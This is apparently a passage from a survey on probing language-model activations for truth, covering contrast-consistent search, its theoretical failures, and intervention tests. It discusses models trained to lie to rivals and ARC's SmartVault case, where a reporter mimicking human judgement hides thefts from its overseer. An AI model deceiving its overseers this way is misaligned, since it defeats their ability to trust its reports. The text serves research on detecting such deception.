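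*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of trained probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and that only probes with similar directions transferred between tasks. It concludes that different tasks have different representations of truth. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, partly because a cosine similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which is far from perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

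The two-activation example also shows that probes can transfer poorly between data sets even when truth affects the activations in the same way in both. Suppose that in a second data set truth again moves the activations by τ(1, 0), but the other feature moves them along (1, −1) instead of (1, 1). Logistic regression now finds (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the direction it found before, and neither probe transfers well to the other data set. The difference of means would be (2, 0) in both cases, so this explanation doesn't apply to the directions that Armstrong and colleagues computed by subtracting averages. Those directions may still include features that happened to accompany correct answers in one set of questions.

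Training on more varied data helps to remove such features. According to Poulis and colleagues, a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on a single task failed to transfer, but that training on more than 40 data sets improved transfer. This suggests that narrow training data causes at least part of the failure.

Changing the prompt can also change the direction. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were nearly perpendicular to those learned from the same statements without the question. Probes trained with different wordings of the request agreed closely, so the change came mainly from asking the model to judge the statement at all.

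Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this effect more systematically for a different property, whether a model is being tested. He wrapped identical tasks in six framings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use, then computed a difference of means for each of the 36 pairings. Two directions from the same pairing but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairings averaged about 0.37. The choice of pairing also determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of testing.

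Noël points out that researchers build truth directions in the same way. His numbers may not carry over to truth directions, but the results of Poulis and colleagues show that his concern applies to them too. A direction can be extremely stable when researchers repeat the experiment with new items, even if the prompt determines most of its orientation.

### What the labels leave open

Even a probe that passes all these tests still separates statements by the labels it learned from, and many properties besides truth could fit those labels. The table compares truth with three of these properties and includes statements that distinguish some of the four.

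| Statement | True | Widely believed | Likely to be written | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Paris is in Spain" | no | no | no | no |
| "Paris is not in France" | no | no | yes | no |
| "Paris is in Spain", from a model told to lie | no | no | no | yes |
| "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" | no | yes | yes | yes |

A probe trained only on statements like the first two could be tracking any of the four. "Paris is not in France" counts as likely because Llama-2-70B assigns France a higher probability than any other country after the words "The city of Paris is not in".

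Marks and Tegmark separated truth from probability by using statements for which the two diverge. In Llama-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log of its probability was 0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for their negated versions. They also trained probes on 10,000 texts that ended with either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well where truth and probability were positively correlated, but worse than chance on some data sets where the correlation was negative. Azaria and Mitchell add that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", but their classifier rated only the second as true.

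This evidence makes "likely to be written" a poor explanation of the best truth directions, at least for simple facts. The directions could still track a subtler property of text, such as whether a reliable source would write it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They trained a one-layer model on artificial data in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, and only much later began separating true statements from false ones along a direction. This separation helped it predict what came next, because one false statement made others more likely.

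If language models acquire truth directions in this way, they benefit from tracking which statements occur together. A popular misconception that most texts repeat might then fall on the "true" side, since the model would have memorised it along with the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a similar pattern of co-occurrence helps models trained on real text, but their toy model describes only one way a truth direction might arise.

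The expected answer is harder to separate from truth, because in most training data the expected answer is the true one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this with a game in which a prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the secret value and the expected answer are always the same, so training a probe on these trials to predict one is identical to training it to predict the other, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". On rival trials the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the secret value and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1.

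Jayabahu tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned from rewards to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value on rival trials. The truth was still linearly decodable, since probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The ally-trained probes may have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which would explain their low scores.

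Training on ally trials doesn't always produce this reversal. In versions of Llama and Mistral that had learned to give every rival the same answer, ally-trained probes still ranked the secret value correctly most of the time, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, two probes were both perfect on new ally trials for the same prompt. On the same set of rival trials, the probe trained on that prompt scored 0.080 and the probe trained on a different prompt scored 0.986. Perfect accuracy when truth and the expected answer agree is therefore weak evidence of which one a probe will follow when they differ.

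Ally trials correspond closely to the 960 SmartVault plans for which the video is accurate, and rival trials to the 40 hidden thefts. Jayabahu's remedy is to include labelled examples of both kinds of trial, but people trying to catch a model that deceives them may have no labelled examples of its deception.

The successful probes also had about twice as much training data, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts. The prompt stated the secret value, so the probes may only have detected a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to infer the value, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie to rivals, probes trained on both kinds of trial did no better than chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, so the information was more than a copy of a word in the prompt. Yet a direction learned when the prompt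 stated the value scored as low as 0.282 when the reward-trained Gemma had to infer it. Separating truth from the expected answer in one task had therefore not produced a general truth direction.

Bürger and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They gave Llama-3-8B role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, some with a reason to lie and some without. A classifier trained only on simple factual statements correctly sorted about 94% of 104 replies that were clearly lies or clearly truthful, compared with 79% for logistic regression. A probe that tracked what the speaker was expected to say should have done badly on the lies, so the result favours the view that the classifier tracks truth. However, the scenarios included the relevant facts, and the sample was small.

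No experiment of this kind has clearly separated truth from what people believe. Marks and Tegmark say they cannot use their statements to distinguish truth from being uncontroversial, widely believed or believed by educated people. Levinstein and Herrmann list similar alternatives, including "true and easy to verify online", and argue that some alternatives will always remain because researchers can label only statements whose truth they can establish. They add that if some labels are wrong, a probe for common beliefs may even score better than a probe for truth.

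TruthfulQA might help separate truth from common opinion, because its questions have popular but false answers. The science direction fails on these questions, as we would expect if it tracked common opinion, but the failure might also come from other differences between the two sets of questions. Armstrong and colleagues computed a direction from TruthfulQA itself, and it identified the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, far more often than the models' own probabilities did. This suggests that the activations distinguish many truths from popular errors, although the direction might only reflect the cautious style in which people write correct answers to trick questions.

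Even a probe that classified every common misconception correctly could still be tracking what well-informed people believe rather than what is true. The people who write the labels know that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon, so the two agree on every example. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes probes with more than two classes, which need not label every statement "true" or "false", but these don't separate truth from the labellers' opinion either. Cases where the model is mistaken would help to show whose opinion a probe tracks, but they also need labels that someone can supply.

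A probe that tracks what well-informed people believe, rather than what is true, would still be accurate on facts about cities, because such people are nearly always right about them. But in the SmartVault, it would behave like the human simulator. It could pass every test on labelled statements and still output "safe" after all 40 hidden thefts.

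## Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on human labels can learn only what the labelers know, so Burns and colleagues tried to train one without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in activation space that classifies opposite answers to the same question in opposite ways, as a direction that tracks truth should.

Burns (2022), in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, explains why this might matter more as models improve. Suppose a language model becomes good enough at predicting news articles to predict future ones. If its developers train it to produce statements that human judges believe, it may make only claims the judges can check, or make false claims they can't recognise as false. A method that doesn't use human judgements treats questions people can answer the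 same way as questions they can't, so Burns thought that success on the first kind would be better evidence about the second.

### How the method works

In CCS, the researcher makes a contrast pair from each of a set of yes-or-no questions by adding each answer in turn, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true, but the researcher trains the probe without labels that identify it. The model processes the two texts separately, and the researcher records its activations at the last token of each, h_yes and h_no.

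The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average of all the "yes" activations, m_yes, from each h_yes, and does the same on the "no" side. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true:

P_yes = σ(w · (h_yes − m_yes) + b)

P_no = σ(w · (h_no − m_no) + b).

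Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

(P_yes + P_no − 1)² + min(P_yes, P_no)².

The first part is the consistency term, which penalises the probe when the probabilities of opposite answers don't add up to 1. A probe that gave every text a probability of 0.5 would incur no penalty from this term. The second part, the confidence term, discourages this because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. If P_yes is 0.8 and P_no is 0.3, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

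P_yes and 1 − P_no are both estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, so CCS averages them. In this example they are 0.8 and 0.7, so the average is 0.75.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because reversing all of a probe's verdicts leaves them just as consistent. Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which takes one bit of information from the labels. They also describe a way to avoid using labels. If two statements get opposite verdicts, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" must give a false statement. The end of the direction where that statement falls is the false end. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

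### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, all small by current standards, on ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, identifying the topic of a news story, choosing the more likely ending of a story and answering questions about a passage. For most datasets, they used 1,000 examples, with 60% for training and 40% for testing. They used about nine prompts per dataset.

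They compared CCS with two other methods. Zero-shot answering picks the answer to which the model gives the higher probability, and they adjusted it so that each answer is picked half the time. Logistic regression uses the correct labels and serves as a ceiling on accuracy.

| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
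| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was 4 points more accurate than zero-shot answers on average, but most of that gain came from T5, and the average gain across the other four models was under 2 points. CCS accuracy also varied less across prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for zero-shot answers. But CCS was more than 12 points less accurate than logistic regression, so the activations contained a good deal of usable information that it did not recover.

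One experiment tests more directly the difference between what a model represents and what it outputs. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, to try to make the models answer wrongly too. Accuracy barely changed for most of the models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

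The prefix may have disrupted UnifiedQA's outputs simply because it made the prompt unusual, so this result may not show a probe reading the truth from a model that has started to say false things. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. With the prefix in place, many of the model's likeliest outputs were numbers and other words unrelated to the question. The result also depended on which activations they used. CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on activations from the decoder, the later part of the network that produces the output.

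Burns and colleagues found better evidence that CCS doesn't just recover the model's output. They gave DeBERTa product reviews with the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, so that its output at the last token should contain little information about the answer. CCS still classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly from the activations at that token, compared with 71.6% for the model's outputs. Probes also transferred between tasks. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, about the same as probes trained on each dataset separately.

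### Why the loss can't single out truth

Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features of a language model besides truth would be consistent under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss does not favour truth over other yes-or-no features of the questions. Let f be any such feature, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. A probe with P_yes = f and P_no = 1 − f has a consistency term of (f + 1 − f − 1)² = 0. Its confidence term is also zero, because either f or 1 − f is zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and it answers each question with the value of f.

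For example, suppose we add "banana" to the end of both texts for two questions and "shed" for two others. One probe tracks the right answer and another the added word. The table uses 0.9 and 0.1 because a linear probe's probabilities never reach 0 or 1.

| Question | Right answer | Added word | Truth probe (P_yes, P_no) | Word probe (P_yes, P_no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | banana | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
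| Is grass green? | yes | shed | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | banana | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | no | shed | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 |

In all eight cases the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is 0.1, so the loss is 0.01. The word probe is right about cats and Paris but wrong about grass and the sum, so it does no better than guessing, yet it has the same loss as the truth probe. There are 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and for each there is a probe with this loss.

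A second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing each probability P with 1 − P leaves the consistency term unchanged, because if two probabilities add up to 1.1, their replacements add up to 0.9, which is just as far from 1. The confidence term can change, because the original version rewards only probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the smallest of P_yes, P_no, 1 − P_yes and 1 − P_no. Reversing a probe's answers to any set of questions then does not change the corrected loss.

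These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe on a real model's activations can compute them or that training would find them. The word probe looks especially hard to build, because "banana" appears in both texts of a pair. An activation that only indicated the presence of "banana" would push P_yes and P_no in the same direction, which the consistency term would penalise.

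Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how a linear probe can still give outputs that depend on whether a text contains "banana" or "shed". Let a be 1 in a "yes" text and −1 in a "no" text, and let v be 1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed". Suppose the model has an activation equal to the product av. In a "banana" pair, this activation is 1 in the "yes" text and −1 in the "no" text, and in a "shed" pair the signs are reversed. A probe on that activation therefore gives opposite outputs for the two texts in every pair. Normalising doesn't remove the activation, because av is 1 in half of the "yes" texts and −1 in the other half, so its average among them is already zero.

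The product is an exclusive-or, like the trapdoor with two switches, and Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that language models do represent such combinations. The truth of a completed text has the same form. If r is 1 when the right answer is yes and −1 when it is no, the text is true exactly when ar is 1. CCS looks for activations that indicate whether the added answer matches something, but the loss does not depend on what it matches.

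### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using film reviews. Each prompt contained a review and a statement that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. With ordinary prompts, the probes classified the reviews well. When they added "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts by which word they contained. The activations still contained the sentiment, because logistic regression could recover it.

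Real prompts are unlikely to contain such words, but many mention someone's opinion. In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues described Alice in the prompt as an expert whom everyone copies, and stated her view of the review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The CCS probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5, but the researchers had to repeat it several times for a version of T5 trained to follow instructions.

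Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might detect only whether two words are the same, since "positive" or "negative" appears once in Alice's opinion and once at the end of the prompt. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the probes found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs, and it fits the results equally well.

A third experiment avoided this by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic and described her as an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. This result is less secure because other unsupervised methods kept their accuracy, as did the instruction-trained T5, and CCS did well when Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other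 models.

Farquhar and colleagues also changed the TruthfulQA prompt without adding a distraction, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. This made the unsupervised probes more accurate. They argue that such an instruction shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. But the instruction may have changed what the model computed rather than what the probe picked up. Poulis and colleagues found that merely asking a model whether a statement is correct changes its truth direction.

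### Where the accuracy comes from

If the loss doesn't single out truth, something else must explain why CCS often finds it. Burns and colleagues had already compared CCS with a method that has no consistency term. They subtracted the normalised activations for one text in each pair from those for the other, and found the direction along which these differences varied most, known as the top principal component. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues report that Scott Emmons pointed to this result in 2023 as a sign that contrast pairs and standard statistical methods account for much of CCS's accuracy. In their own experiments, the two methods also agreed with each other more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

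This doesn't show that consistency is irrelevant, because the simpler method rewards it too. Let s and t be the totals that a direction gives to the "yes" and "no" texts of a pair, each averaging zero after normalisation. As Laurito and colleagues show, the variance of their difference is

Var(s − t) = E[s²] + E[t²] − 2E[st].

The first two terms are large when the totals are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when s and t have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency.

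Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the confidence and consistency terms separately by training probes on Llama-2-7B with one term of the loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS works well, the confidence term alone gave accuracies from 81% to 100%, while the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. Consistency is easy to achieve along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. The probe's totals are then all close to zero and its probabilities all close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 regardless of the texts' content. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and in a well-designed set of contrast pairs, truth is often one of them.

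They propose requiring s and t to cancel out relative to their size. An exact calculation can find the best direction by this standard, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights. At the token that gives the answer, the new method performs about as well as CCS and the top principal component. At the full stop after it, the top principal component gets 51% on statements about cities, compared with 98% for a typical CCS probe and 99% for the new method. Consistency therefore helps, at least when truth isn't the most prominent difference within pairs.

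Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, examined how unusual the CCS direction is. On some easy datasets, linear probes with random, untrained weights averaged 75% accuracy. Keeping the better of each probe's two signs explains part of this, but on 400 questions it would raise pure guessing only to about 52%. Truth must have been so prominent in those activations that a random direction often correlated with it. Burns made the fair point that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

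Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Roger took this to mean that there are many truth-like features and that it might be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs.

But perpendicular probes can detect the same feature. If two activations both rise for true texts and fall for false ones, a probe on either activation works, and the two probes are perpendicular. Roger also found that accuracy fell to about 50% when he removed the single direction given by the difference between the average activations for true and false texts, which fits this explanation. Burns similarly replied that the number of directions matters less than whether they sort texts differently.

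Roger's most damaging result for the idea behind CCS is that trained probes sometimes had a higher loss on new test questions than a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4, which has a loss of 0.2. The trained probes did worse because they confidently rated both answers to a question true, or both false. Their averaged answers were still mostly right, so a probe can be accurate without the consistency that was supposed to show it tracks truth.

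### Repairs

Cluster normalisation, which Laurito and colleagues propose, deals with distractions such as "banana". They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which cancels out anything that has opposite values in the two, including truth. The averages still reflect the added word, so clustering them separates the "banana" prompts from the "shed" prompts. They then normalise each cluster separately. Among the "yes" texts in the "banana" cluster, the product av is always 1, so subtracting their average removes it. The difference between true and false texts remains as long as the cluster contains some questions whose answer is yes and some whose answer is no.

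On film reviews with random words, this raised the average accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, and that of the top principal component from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression reached 94%. Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't address the difference between a model's own knowledge and knowledge it simulates.

In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues replace the loss with one based on the midpoint and displacement of each pair, and report a tentative gain in accuracy. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the improved probes' outputs cluster around 0.5, which casts doubt on reading them as probabilities.

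Unbalanced data is another problem for CCS, and it is harder to fix in the setting the method was meant for. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often, which takes labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that the method can fail without this balance. Normalisation may be one reason. Suppose an activation is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and the question is whether the diamond is safe. It is safe in 900 of the 1,000 SmartVault plans, so the average among the "yes" texts is 0.8. Subtracting this average puts the safe plans at 0.2 and the thefts at −1.8, with a variance of 0.36. A feature of the same size that divided the plans evenly would keep a variance of 1 and be much more prominent. To balance the plans, the owner would have to know which ones end in theft.

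### Coherence and belief

Coherence under negation is a reasonable standard for belief. If someone seemed 90% sure that the diamond was in the vault and 90% sure that it wasn't, we would doubt that they had a settled belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein include coherence among their standards for belief in language models. But CCS relies on inferring belief from coherence, which is much weaker than inferring a lack of belief from incoherence.

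Both of ARC's reporters give a single answer for each plan, so a probe that matched either one would have a loss of zero. Training on labels from people who trust the video penalises the direct translator's warnings about hidden thefts, whereas CCS neither penalises nor rewards them.

Stricter tests of coherence would rule out some probes that don't track what the model knows. The word probe outputs "yes" for "Are cats mammals?" and for "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" because both prompts end in "banana", but it outputs "no" for a prompt that asks whether both are true and ends in "shed". A loss that also checked statements joined by "and" would penalise this inconsistency, but not a probe that tracked the opinions of a consistent person, however mistaken. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem for any method that relies on consistency, because powerful models will be able to represent what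 many other agents believe.

Burns saw this problem from the start, and said the paper did not show that language models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that CCS could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say. Burns hoped that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. It might represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but there would be little reason for it to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would think so unless the prompt mentioned him. Researchers could then list the candidate features and use further tests to choose among them.

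If there were only two candidates, this could work very well for the SmartVault. The owner could recognise the human simulator, because its answers would always match what the video suggests, and rely on the other candidate. With hundreds of candidates, ruling out the human simulator would still leave hundreds that gave conflicting answers about the hidden thefts. Farquhar and colleagues think the second case is more likely, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Their experiments don't settle the matter, because Alice's opinion displaced the review's sentiment only in prompts that described Alice, and Burns allowed for exceptions of that kind.

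Even with a short list of candidates, it would be unclear whether CCS measures the model's coherence or only the probe's. The probe produces the probabilities, and training adjusts it until they add up to 1. When a person's beliefs are coherent, it is partly because the person revises one belief in light of another. CCS doesn't test whether the model does anything comparable, or whether it uses the direction at all. In the experiment with random words, both the added word and the review's sentiment could be decoded from the same activations, and the loss doesn't depend on which of them the model's later layers use.

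## Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Logistic regression, the difference of means and CCS all choose a direction by how well it sorts inputs. None of them measures what the rest of the network does with the activations along that direction.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of principle for determining what an internal state represents. Under information principles, which concern the state's causes, a state represents X if it correlates with X under the right conditions, such as those in which the system evolved or learned. Under use principles, which concern its effects, a state represents X, roughly, if it drives processing and behaviour directed at X. For example, if a unit in a network fires at pictures of cats, that is evidence under information principles that it represents cats, and if amplifying the unit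 makes the system talk about cats, that is evidence under use principles.

The information a state carries seems to explain what it represents well for perception, but less well for abstract concepts such as addition. How the state is used often leaves open which of several things it represents. Philosophers therefore increasingly appeal to both. Dretske, for example, required that a state indicate something and that learning make it a cause of behaviour because it does. Probing alone shows only what information a state carries.

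Neuroscience has a similar dispute. Researchers train classifiers on brain scans to tell, for example, whether someone is looking at a face or a house, and often conclude that the part of the brain they scanned represents the difference. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false, because a classifier can use patterns that the brain does not. It is very hard to change one chosen pattern of activity in a human brain and see what follows, but doing so in an artificial network takes a few lines of code.

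### Standards for representation and belief

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

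Harding turns each condition into an experiment. A successful probe is enough to show that the activations carry information about a property. To test whether the system uses that information, a researcher changes the activations to make probes' predictions of the property less certain, and checks whether the system gets worse at its task in the expected way. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information that the subject is singular should bring both to about 50%. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its performance might also suffer, but this wouldn't show that it had been using the information.

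The test for misrepresentation starts from a mistake the model makes. For example, a model that judges grammar might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations until probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

Others doubt that misrepresentation belongs on the list. Chalmers sees it more as something a good theory must allow for than as a principle for working out what a state represents. *Representation in large language models* doesn't include it among its four conditions. Unlike Harding's account, the paper also favors not tying representation to a particular task.

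Belief requires more than representation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, what we decode should mostly be true.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent, extend to combinations of sentences, and survive rewording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict.
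- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy in their list because true beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds. They considered asking only for reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misleading text might reasonably believe falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test. They admit that they include uniformity for the researcher's benefit. A model that tracked the truth in a different way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs about a new subject. That would be a serious problem for the owner of the SmartVault, who has labels only for the plans that people understand.

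They find that whether a model uses a representation is the hardest standard to test. With grammar, we know which word should change, but the effect of a belief depends on what else is going on in the system. Having more true beliefs helps both a model that is trying to inform us and one that is trying to deceive us, but the two will say very different things.

### Erasing, adding and patching

Let h be the activations at one point in a network and u a vector of length 1, so that u · h is the position of h along u. Researchers have three main ways to test whether the network uses that position.

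The first is to erase it by replacing h with h − (u · h)u. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Slobodkin and colleagues found that linear probes could separate questions that a passage answers from questions it doesn't. When they erased the directions the probes used, the models got worse at declining to answer questions the passage didn't answer.

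Another method, steering, replaces h with h + αu, where α sets the strength. Patching instead copies activations from another run of the network, either all of h or only its component along u.

The result is evidence that the model uses the information if the output changes as it would if the fact were different, random changes of the same size have much less effect, and the network's other abilities remain intact. If there is no effect, that is evidence against use, but only if the fact should have affected that output and the network has no second copy of the information it could use instead.

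These conditions matter in the SmartVault. Suppose one of the predictor's activations stands for "the diamond is gone" and another for "someone has tampered with the camera". The predictor outputs a picture of an empty pedestal only if the diamond is gone and nobody has tampered with the camera.

| Plan | Gone | Tampered | Predicted picture | Picture after flipping "gone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | no | no | diamond | empty pedestal |
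| Open theft | yes | no | empty pedestal | diamond |
| Hidden theft | yes | yes | diamond | diamond |

Flipping "gone" changes the predicted picture for 960 plans, but not for the 40 hidden thefts. A researcher who ran the test only on hidden thefts would wrongly conclude that the predictor never uses this activation. Evidence that the predictor uses the activation has to come from the other plans, and applying that evidence to the hidden thefts assumes that the activation represents the same thing in both sets of plans.

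Interventions can also make a network appear to use information that it does not use. This can happen because the same activations carry information about many properties, as Harding discusses. An edit meant to remove information about whether a noun is singular might also scramble information about which words depend on which. Harding therefore recommends training probes for the other properties and checking that the edit leaves their outputs almost unchanged.

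Another reason is that an edit can push the network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose activation d is 1 in hidden thefts and 0 otherwise, and later layers ignore it. A second activation, z, is 0 for every plan, but any other value of z would change the predicted picture. A probe that adds d and z, with direction u = (0.71, 0.71), is always right. Its weight on z doesn't affect its accuracy, so training without a penalty on large weights leaves that weight where it started.

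| Intervention | Resulting (d, z) | Does the picture change? |
|---|---|---|
| None, hidden theft | (1, 0) | – |
| None, safe plan | (0, 0) | – |
| Erase u in a hidden theft | (0.5, −0.5) | yes |
| Add 2.8u to a safe plan | (2, 2) | yes |
| Copy the theft's position along u into a safe plan | (0.5, 0.5) | yes |
| Copy both activations from the theft into a safe plan | (1, 0) | no |

Three interventions suggest that the predictor uses what the probe reads, but it never does in ordinary operation. Each works by moving z away from 0. The last intervention gives the right answer because the predictor actually enters the state (1, 0). Large additions are especially risky because they take the activations furthest from their normal range.

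### Edits to facts and to a game board

Ravichander and colleagues trained networks that contained information about tense, which was irrelevant to the networks' task. Only an intervention could show whether that information affected the networks' answers.

Chalmers describes a well-known use of patching to find where a language model stores a fact. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model continues with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations one place at a time to see where this brought it back. Apart from the last layer, restoring certain activations in the middle of the network had the largest effect. When they retrained that part of the model to produce "Rome", it also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

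The advice is good evidence that the model uses the edited information, because nobody had trained it to give that advice. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could easily do so, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

The Othello model gives a stronger result. Researchers edited its activations so that a probe read a white piece on e4 instead of a black one, and the model then made moves that were legal with a white piece there. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's pieces, so changing the colour of one piece changes which moves are legal. An edit that merely disrupted the model would be very unlikely to change its moves in just this way. The edited board may be one that no real game could reach, but this matters much less when the model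 responds to it correctly.

A researcher can still misdescribe what the model represents. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that probing the same model for black and white squares gives very different results from probing it in terms of whose turn it is. The model may not divide up the board the way a researcher would.

Marks and Tegmark tried a similar edit with truth. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, they asked a model whether a statement was true or false, moved the statement's activations along a truth direction, and compared the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" before and after. According to Schouten and colleagues, of the directions tested, the difference of means most increased the probability that the model would call a false statement true. This shows that the direction affects the model's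 answer, but a direction that tracked only the expected answer would pass the same test, because the test measures only the answer.

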